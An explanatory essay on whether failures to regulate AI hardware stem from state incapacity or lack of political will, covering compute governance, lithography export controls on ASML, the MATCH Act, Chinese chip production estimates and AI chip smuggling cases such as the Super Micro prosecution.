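# State capacity and political will in the regulation of AI hardware

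## What regulating AI hardware involves, and how to tell inability from unwillingness

Governments regulate AI hardware by monitoring, licensing or restricting the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. The field is young; the United States introduced its first broad controls on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. When such a rule fails, the state may have lacked the means to enforce it, or its leaders may have decided that enforcement was not worthwhile. These two failures look much alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors will not help if the agency has been told to ignore violations, nor will a stern order enable it to find chips that it lacks the means to trace.

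### Chips, compute and the supply chain

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. AI chips developed from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began training AI systems on GPUs around 2010 to 2012. Compute is the processing power that AI chips supply and, loosely, the hardware itself. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step on two numbers.

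Developers need compute to train a model, which takes an enormous number of operations once, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Each run takes little compute, but there are so many that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth in training compute for notable models at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

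A simple count of chips is a poor measure of compute because chips differ in speed. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute, so a thousand chips each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. The conversion does not account for how much memory a chip has, how fast it reads that memory or how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours. These also affect a chip's value to a developer, and they can all differ a good deal between two chips of equal arithmetic speed.

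The supply chain for a chip starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, so supply is narrowest at this first step. Chip design and fabrication are separate businesses. Nvidia, which designs chips, held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. TSMC of Taiwan did about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung did the rest. The processor is then packaged with high-bandwidth memory so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data.

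Server makers mount the packages, often eight to a machine. One such Nvidia system draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, of the kind that Amazon's cloud division had announced by early 2024, therefore needs 2,500 systems and some 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. The servers end up in data centres, of which perhaps 140 in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Most AI developers own no such building and rent instead, and outside China three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market.

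### Monitoring, licensing, restricting

A government that monitors this chain finds out who has how much compute and, if it can, what they do with it. An executive order signed by President Biden in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Licensing goes further by requiring permission for an activity, such as selling a chip abroad or, in some proposals, using more than a set amount of compute. Restriction means forbidding or capping an activity, as the United States did when it barred sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. In practice, licensing becomes a ban if officials refuse every application.

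Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is better suited to regulation than other inputs to AI because compute has four properties that data, algorithms and talent do not share to the same degree.

Large concentrations of AI hardware are detectable because tens of thousands of chips in one place need power lines, cooling plant and building permits, and the site is visible from orbit. This mainly helps with monitoring, but only up to a point. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also run ordinary software, so finding the building does not reveal whether anyone inside is training a model.

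Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and read their specifications, but they cannot measure researchers' talent in the same way. Monitoring needs such numbers, and licensing needs them even more, because a licensing rule has to set a threshold above which it applies. Such thresholds become outdated as better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and some worrying systems use little compute to begin with. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures at a superhuman level using about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4.

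Governments can license and restrict chips only because chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. By contrast, nobody can recall an algorithm after publication; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Once a chip has been sold, the buyer holds the power to exclude, so a government can shut out a third party only through the buyer or through some control it kept over the chip.

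Finally, few firms make the key products in AI hardware. This helps with monitoring and licensing, because regulators have few companies' records to inspect. It helps most with restriction, because a rule that binds one company can cut off a whole class of product. How much a government gains depends on where those companies are.

Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that society could monitor and restrict AI compute, "should it choose to do so". Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion for that reason healthy. The larger reservation is about whether feasible measures will be carried out. The 2024 paper itself reports serious doubts about whether the US export controls were well enforced, and it describes some of the mechanisms it surveys as still needing fundamental research.

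### Capacity and will

State capacity is what a state can do if it decides to. Much of the scholarship on it goes back to *The autonomous power of the state, its origins, mechanisms and results* (1984), in which the sociologist Michael Mann separated two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can decide without bargaining with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout society. Absolutist kings could order almost anything but had few officials to carry out their orders. A commerce ministry is in a similar position if it can ban a chip overnight but has nobody at the port to inspect shipments.

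For hardware it helps to divide capacity into four parts:

- Technical means are the instruments and methods that work well enough to detect, measure or block what a rule covers. Satellite images can find most large data centres but cannot tell a training run from a payroll system.
- Administrative capacity is staff, money, expertise and data. A condition that a foreign buyer must keep its chips on site is worth little without inspectors to visit and count them.
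- Legal authority is the power that statute gives an agency to make and enforce a rule. An agency with power over the sale of chips abroad may have none over a foreign customer who rents the same chips across a network.
- Reach is the ability to act on firms, goods and sites outside the state's territory. Washington cannot keep an ASML machine in the Netherlands unless the Dutch government helps or the United States has some hold over ASML itself.

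Political will is the readiness of those in power to adopt a rule, pay for it and keep enforcing it when enforcement does damage. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining political will*, in particular require that enough decision makers intend to support the specific measure and that their support is committed. They admit that commitment is hard to establish and observers have to infer it from signals. With chips, the most telling signals come when enforcement leads to lost sales for a domestic firm, a quarrel with an ally, or retaliation such as China's own controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

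Some scholars would drop the term "political will". *Understanding change as politics, not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, recommends treating inaction as a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted and nobody gains by acting alone. This is a fair warning against blaming unexplained inaction on a lack of political will. But inability and unwillingness are still different, because a government that lets chips through to avoid losing the trade to a neighbour has still made a choice. Treating that choice as a collective action problem changes the remedy to an agreement with the neighbour.

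### Why an unenforced rule is hard to read

An export agency might go a year without penalising anyone for diverting AI chips, which means moving legally sold chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Perhaps nobody diverted any, or smugglers did and the agency never noticed. Perhaps the agency noticed but had no investigator free, or an investigator completed the case and a minister's office took no action. All four cases produce the same record of zero penalties, so the record alone cannot show which one occurred. Social scientists call this an identification problem.

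The political scientist Alisha Holland has done the most to challenge the view, which mostly prevailed in earlier comparative research, that laws go unenforced because of thin resources or poor control of the bureaucracy. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, argued that politicians often withhold sanctions on purpose, for votes as well as for private gain. She called this forbearance, the intentional and revocable non-enforcement of law. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, identifies it with three questions. The first is whether the state has the capacity to enforce the law; if it doesn't, this is ordinary weak enforcement. If it does, the second is whether the people in charge of implementation want something other than what the law prescribes. If they do, the third is whether they can reverse their leniency at will. They are forbearing if they can, and have in effect legalised the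 conduct if they can't. Her example is President Obama's suspension in 2012 of the deportation of young immigrants, when the immigration authorities had the agents and budget to deport them.

The condition about reversal matters for chips because a government can rewrite its rule to permit a sale. Sales made under the new rule are not enforcement failures, whether or not they are good policy.

In *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, Holland counted operations against unlicensed street vendors in three Latin American capitals. In Bogotá, mayors who drew their support from better-off voters ran almost five times as many operations as mayors who represented the poor. In Lima and Santiago, each district elects its own mayor, and poor districts carried out fewer operations per vendor than better-off districts with the same budget, by 78 per cent in Lima and 73 per cent in Santiago. Poverty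 made no difference across the districts of Bogotá, where the city mayor appoints the administrators. Weak bureaucracy does not easily explain why poverty would matter only where the local official needs the votes of the poor.

Holland divides the number of operations by the number of vendors, because a raw count cannot distinguish full control of a few offences from weak control of many. Smuggled chips are harder to count than vendors who work in the open street, so figures for seizures and fines in the chip trade usually come without the total number of offences needed to interpret them.

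### Incapacity or interest: the argument over treaties

Scholars of international law have had the same dispute about states that break treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states rarely violate treaties wilfully. More often, they think, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time. The capacity a state needs depends on whose conduct the treaty governs. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must build a system of domestic regulation that changes what power stations and drivers do. "Quite apart from political will", they write, this takes scientific judgement, bureaucratic skill and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the parties had fully met their duty to report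 their consumption of the chemicals it controls. An expert group found that most of those in default were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that such evidence suffers from selection. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase after rehearsals are cut by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States likewise mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. As treaties require larger changes in behaviour, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation will sustain a cut of 5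 per cent, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 per cent.

Some states have violated agreements they could have complied with. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the United States built two aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. A lack of technical skill doesn't explain either violation. In several fisheries agreements, the worst offenders were often developed countries that could have paid to monitor catches if they had thought it was in their interest.

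One of their examples comes close to hardware regulation. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but it had little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. The regime then began to require a piece of equipment, separate ballast tanks, and port states could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Admirers of Chayes and Chayes credit the new transparency, while Downs and colleagues credit the penalty. Each was probably necessary for the other to work, since an inspector can see a tank in port far more easily than a slick in mid-ocean, and the threat of detention gives the owner a reason to care about the inspection.

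Theory alone will not show whether a failure to regulate AI hardware comes from inability or unwillingness, because the rules give grounds to expect both. They govern private firms, often abroad, and Chayes and Chayes expect states to lack capacity in such cases. They also forbid very profitable sales, where Downs and colleagues expect self-interest to outweigh compliance.

### Three tests

One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to check whether enforcement changes when orders change but resources do not. *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement* (Dewey, Woll and Ronconi, 2021) argues that incapacity is structural and should stay fairly constant, whereas swings in enforcement tend to follow the government's political attitude. If chip seizures triple in the months after a minister's instruction, with the same staff and budget, the earlier low rate was probably a choice. This is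 not certain, because Holland notes that states which struggle with routine work can still stage a crackdown. A burst of raids is therefore good evidence that the agency could act that month, but weaker evidence that it could do so every month.

A second test is whether failure persists when will is high and money is available. The nearest precedent concerns export controls. When inspectors went into Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, they found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among other countries. Chayes and Chayes remark that the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably highest in those countries. If their governments could not stop the trade, more resolve probably would not have stopped it either. But Chayes and Chayes only presume that will was high. An observer who infers high will from the importance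 of the subject, or low will from the failure itself, is arguing in a circle. The evidence of will has to come from somewhere else, preferably from acts that require some sacrifice, such as a new appropriation, the prosecution of a prominent domestic firm or the refusal of a large sale.

The last test is to find the step at which enforcement stops. There are four: detecting a breach, investigating it, deciding whether to act, and imposing the punishment. *Enforcement Process Tracing* (Bozçağa and Holland 2018) develops a similar method for squatters in Colombian cities and building permits in Turkish ones, following decisions from one office to the next and comparing the results with a statistical baseline. The step matters because inability and unwillingness can both leave breaches of the same treaty unanswered. Under the naval treaty, according to the account that Downs and colleagues cite,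 the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited a response to those that officials did know about or suspect.

When enforcement of a chip rule stops at detection, that suggests weak technical means or limited reach. When it stops at investigation, that suggests too few staff or no access to a foreign warehouse. A complete file that no one signs points to a lack of will. Trouble at the punishment stage may come from a statute that sets fines too low, or again from a lack of will. Failures at the early stages are harder to interpret, because an agency that doesn't want to find violations can avoid looking for them, and officials who expect a refusal from above may never send the file up. Dewey and colleagues make the related point that non-enforcement often takes work, through a series of small discretionary acts that block or alter what the law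 prescribes. A failure at detection is therefore weak evidence unless one also checks what happened when the orders changed.

### Capacity as the residue of past will

The main objection to this distinction is that capacity and will are not independent, because legislatures fund agencies. Congress sets the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on chips, so a small staff there may simply reflect an earlier political choice. Holland concedes in a footnote that governments can withdraw resources precisely in order not to enforce. Capacity also affects will, since leaders are less likely to back a rule that their officials expect to fail.

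The objection that a lack of capacity reflects an earlier lack of will is largely right over a decade or two, and a history of chip controls over that period would mostly be a history of political will. The objection is much weaker over a year or two. A minister who takes office determined to stop diversion inherits the inspectors, databases and statutes that predecessors left. Hiring and training take time even when the money arrives at once, and a new statute needs a majority. During that period, an order from the top will release a file that an official has been holding back, but it will not produce an inspector in Kuala Lumpur. A reformer who confuses the two problems will spend a year on the wrong remedy. It is consistent to say that an agency could not police a rule in one year because legislators had declined to fund enforcement three years earlier, as long as the dates are given.

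A state's political will cannot always supply the capacity it lacks. An inspection may require another government's consent, which a legislature cannot secure through its own budget. Regulation may also depend on a technical method that no laboratory has yet made work. A legislature can fund the research but cannot determine when it will succeed.

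## Restricting the machines that make advanced chips

Governments are best able to enforce controls at the start of the supply chain, where they need to track a few hundred large machines instead of millions of chips. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, but it has shipped hundreds of older deep-ultraviolet machines, which Chinese firms now use to make AI chips. The Dutch government could have stopped sales of both, so the difference mostly reflects what it was willing to forbid. The United States has spent several years trying either to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their restrictions or to limit sales without their agreement.

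### What the machines do

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography that lets them print smaller patterns than dry machines can. Chipmakers can print still finer features by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used this method to reach what the industry calls 7-nanometre production in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work.

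Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, is very hard to produce and direct. To produce it, a laser hits microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Most materials absorb the light, so the machine has to direct it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. According to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, ASML spent more than twenty years working on the light source with the German laser maker TRUMPF and the American firm Cymer, which it bought in 2013. The finished machine has hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news report. A competitor would have to reproduce that supplier network as well as the design, which largely explains why ASML has none.

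### Why a machine is easier to control than a chip

One official could use a spreadsheet to track the machines that make advanced chips. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and even early ones cost more than $100 million. Immersion DUV machines are cheaper but still few. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+, puts the number in Chinese plants at more than 300. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 alone.

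The maker of a chipmaking machine also keeps some power to exclude users after the sale, because the machine needs ongoing service. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate tools and swap parts. A chip will run for years without any help from Nvidia, so the power to exclude passes to the buyer when the chip is sold.

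Nobody knows exactly how strong that hold is. Some experts think the tools in China's advanced plants would be inoperable within a year of losing service, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) predicts falling yields within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because the toolmakers hire most of their service engineers in China, and these engineers could keep doing the same job for a Chinese employer at a higher salary. Parts would be harder for China to replace. The laser in a DUV machine wears out and usually comes from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear how well a Chinese replacement would work.

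US rules already forbid the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to service tools in China's advanced plants, and those plants have kept running. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's most advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. This is some evidence against predictions that plants would suddenly stop without servicing. It is weaker evidence for lithography, where Chinese firms are far from the frontier, than for etching and deposition tools, where they are at or near it.

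The Dutch case comes close to testing what happens when orders change but resources stay the same. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, and no EUV machine has gone there since. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead. The Netherlands began to require licences for some DUV models in 2023, but Chinese firms still bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The same government dealt with the same company in both cases, and it kept the machine it had decided to withhold out of China. The DUV sales it permitted were not enforcement failures as Holland defines them, because the law allowed them.

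### How American rules reach foreign goods

Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave a country's territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends American control to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the October 2022 controls, the rule covers a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Advanced plants everywhere use American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan needs an American licence to go to China if its performance exceeds the threshold. In December 2024 the Bureau created further rules of this type, which also cover some chipmaking equipment.

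In theory, Washington could use the same method against ASML, whose machines contain American technology. It could fine the company, seize its assets or cut it off from American suppliers. So far it has mostly tightened its own rules first and given the Dutch and Japanese governments time to follow.

There are practical reasons for this patience. Cutting off ASML would also hurt TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and has nowhere else to buy EUV machines. Evidence of a forbidden repair would be in service records in the Netherlands and at plants in China, where American investigators cannot search on their own authority. A company that complies with American law may also break Chinese law, because Beijing adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A Dutch licensing officer, by contrast, can stop a shipment by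 refusing an export licence.

The United States has some leverage of its own. Cymer is an American company even though ASML owns it, and the US government could restrict the use of its light sources without claiming any power over the Dutch machine. But this works best as a threat that leads the Dutch government to act. American control over lithography therefore depends partly on Dutch and Japanese political will, which the United States can influence, though doing so somewhat strains its alliances.

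### The MATCH Act in early December 2026

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress in April 2026 to end the grace period. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives American officials 150 days to get allied supplier countries to adopt its restrictions. Allies would have to stop selling any model of immersion DUV machine to China, except to existing foreign-owned plants. They would also have to stop providing equipment and servicing to the plants of named Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

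If an ally did not comply, the United States would claim jurisdiction over its machines if they contained any amount of controlled American content or a chip presumably designed with American software. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps of its own. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would constrain the White House as well as the Dutch government. Congress is trying to bind an administration that may not share its political will. ChinaTalk notes that the executive branch has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024 and has considered loosening them. The Commerce Department can currently approve licences for listed Chinese firms at its discretion. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes how a statute would remove much of that discretion.

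The Dutch government openly opposes the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters on a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government aimed to prevent it from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. The Dutch government says it prefers to license case by case and calls the bill's claim over foreign machines unacceptable. Dutch critics add that Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up its business there. Supporters of the bill also appeal to fairness, and the Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), an advocacy paper, points out that American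 toolmakers face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors escape.

By 4 December the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two bills on the sale and tracking of AI chips. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but congressional leaders had not released the final compromise text, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signed this one at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

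Earlier versions of the bill would have barred ASML's employees from servicing restricted machines, while the negotiators' new version allows it with American permission. The April text also required a licence, but it obliged officials to refuse the applications. If the final law leaves officials free to approve them, the use of the bill's strongest measure will again depend on the administration's will, and the sponsors wrote the bill because they doubted that will.

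### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Keeping machines out of China does not help if a Chinese company can have its chips made on the same machines in Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers.

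In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained how a foundry (a contract chipmaker) could miss such an order. The Bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the legal performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the transistor limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could forbid the foundry to study the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even with the file, so the foundry had to rely on what the customer told it.

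Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world unless they can show that an exemption applies. They can do so by working with chip designers or packaging companies that the Bureau has approved. They can also rely on an "authorized" designer, which must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China, and give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau. Since 13 April 2026, designers have also had to apply for full approval to keep their authorized status, which lapses 180 days after they apply.

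Enforcement had stalled because violations were hard to detect, so the Bureau regulated something easier to detect. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company, so it does not have to trust the customer's claims about performance. The screening still depends on what designers report about themselves and on foundries being willing to turn away business.

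### How much China can make

Estimates of Chinese production vary widely, partly because forecasters count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its 2026 output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the edges of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share reaches only 6 per cent.

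Figures in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, look far larger. The market researcher TrendForce expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to reach 5 million in 2026. This forecast seems to cover the whole Chinese market, including imports, since another firm, IDC, counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year and put Nvidia's share at 34 per cent, which implies a total of about 2 million. IDC also counted 572,000 Huawei chips, which fits Epoch AI's estimate if output rises in the second half. However, CSIS's earlier projection of 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later figure of 800,000 for 2025.

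The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers build by stacking memory dies. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 probably use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on smuggled or stockpiled HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American ban on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

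Even the estimate of 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix of South Korea. Epoch AI also counts output from XMC, a smaller maker that has been building a production line since 2024 but has no confirmed production.

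As the memory shortage eases, the lithography controls will matter more. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, partly because SMIC cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

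In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026. Controls that preserve a large American lead may therefore still leave China with a lot of compute. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory, and that for now it probably can.

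A state-backed Chinese company began mass-producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). It plans to make about five that year and twenty in 2027, less than a tenth of the number of ASML machines already in Chinese plants. Its machines are still far from matching ASML's.

A Chinese team completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, but it has not yet produced a working chip. Beijing is aiming for 2028, people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, and some South Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* points out that no primary source ever confirmed earlier Chinese media reports of mass production in 2026. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV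 light source, while ASML was already using 250 watts in mass production in 2018. ASML's EUV monopoly will therefore probably last until at least 2030. Control over DUV machines is likely to weaken sooner, as Chinese engineers learn to maintain the ones they have.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Dassen and the Dutch government both argue that tighter controls would accelerate China's development of competing tools. This is plausible, because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML becomes a test customer for local suppliers, whose inferior machines it would otherwise have little reason to spend years improving. Software can improve in the same way, when shortages push Chinese AI developers onto Huawei's chips and their complaints help Huawei to fix its programs. The brokerage Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market to rise from 28 per cent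 in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028.

One reply is that China would replace foreign suppliers anyway. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Chinese observers quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) also say substitution is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, selling China more machines would not slow substitution much.

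The other reply is that substitutes matter only if they are good enough and numerous enough. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. A control can increase China's effort to develop substitutes and still leave it with less compute than it would have had under open trade.

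This second reply is strong for lithography, which CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls China's most stubborn bottleneck. It is much weaker for etching and deposition, where a ban may cost foreign toolmakers their sales and delay Chinese chipmakers only briefly. That favours narrow controls, and Congress has narrowed the MATCH Act slightly by dropping a countrywide ban on one type of etching tool.

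The timing of a control matters as well as its breadth. A ban announced long in advance gives Chinese firms a reason to replace foreign suppliers while they can still buy from them. Huawei acquired its stock of foreign memory this way, and CXMT and YMTC have already stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. The MATCH Act would give them at least another 150 days, and the risk of further stockpiling is acknowledged in its provision for extending the deadline.

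## Chip smuggling into China and what it shows about tracking

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Chips are much harder to track than lithography machines, since a forklift can move a server that holds eight of them. Governments have prosecuted a growing number of smugglers but have seldom intercepted the chips. Estimates of how many got through differ by a factor of five or more.

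### How a legal sale becomes a diversion

Most AI chips ship inside servers, which makers such as Super Micro Computer of California sell to cloud companies and distributors around the world. Smuggling starts with a buyer that looks legitimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, models two kinds. A shell company buys modest quantities from resellers and sends them all to China. A real cloud company can buy in bulk from the server maker, keep some of the servers and send the rest to China. Both declare themselves the end user.

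Smugglers route the goods through a country to which American firms can export without a licence. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were such countries until 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for them, and for Indonesia and Brazil, that exempts only buyers with headquarters in the United States. Before then, no official had to approve a sale to these countries in advance, and the paperwork could look valid when the goods left the United States, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes of a case in Los Angeles.

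In the third country, a logistics firm repacks the servers and the exporter mislabels them. Malaysian customs officers have found AI servers declared as "computer components", and Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments relabelled as tea or toys. Brokers in China then sell the servers, sometimes for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Selling them is legal in China, so the brokers can advertise, and journalists can observe these sales more easily than the servers' transit through the third country.

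### The Super Micro case

The largest case so far became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom the authorities call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a company in South-East Asia to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro allegedly delivered them through Taiwan, and the buyer had a shipping firm put them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

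Prosecutors call the buyer only Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources in identifying it as OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI cloud, and reports that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

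The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This figure measures purchases, though news reports often treat it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors say most of the servers went on to China, but they give a value only for those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which was at least $510 million.

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts well before that. Sales to the buyer reached nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and the company audited the buyer and paused shipments in October. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, around the time prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers began to leave for China. Super Micro had a lot to lose by stopping, since the front company accounted for 5% of its earnings in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

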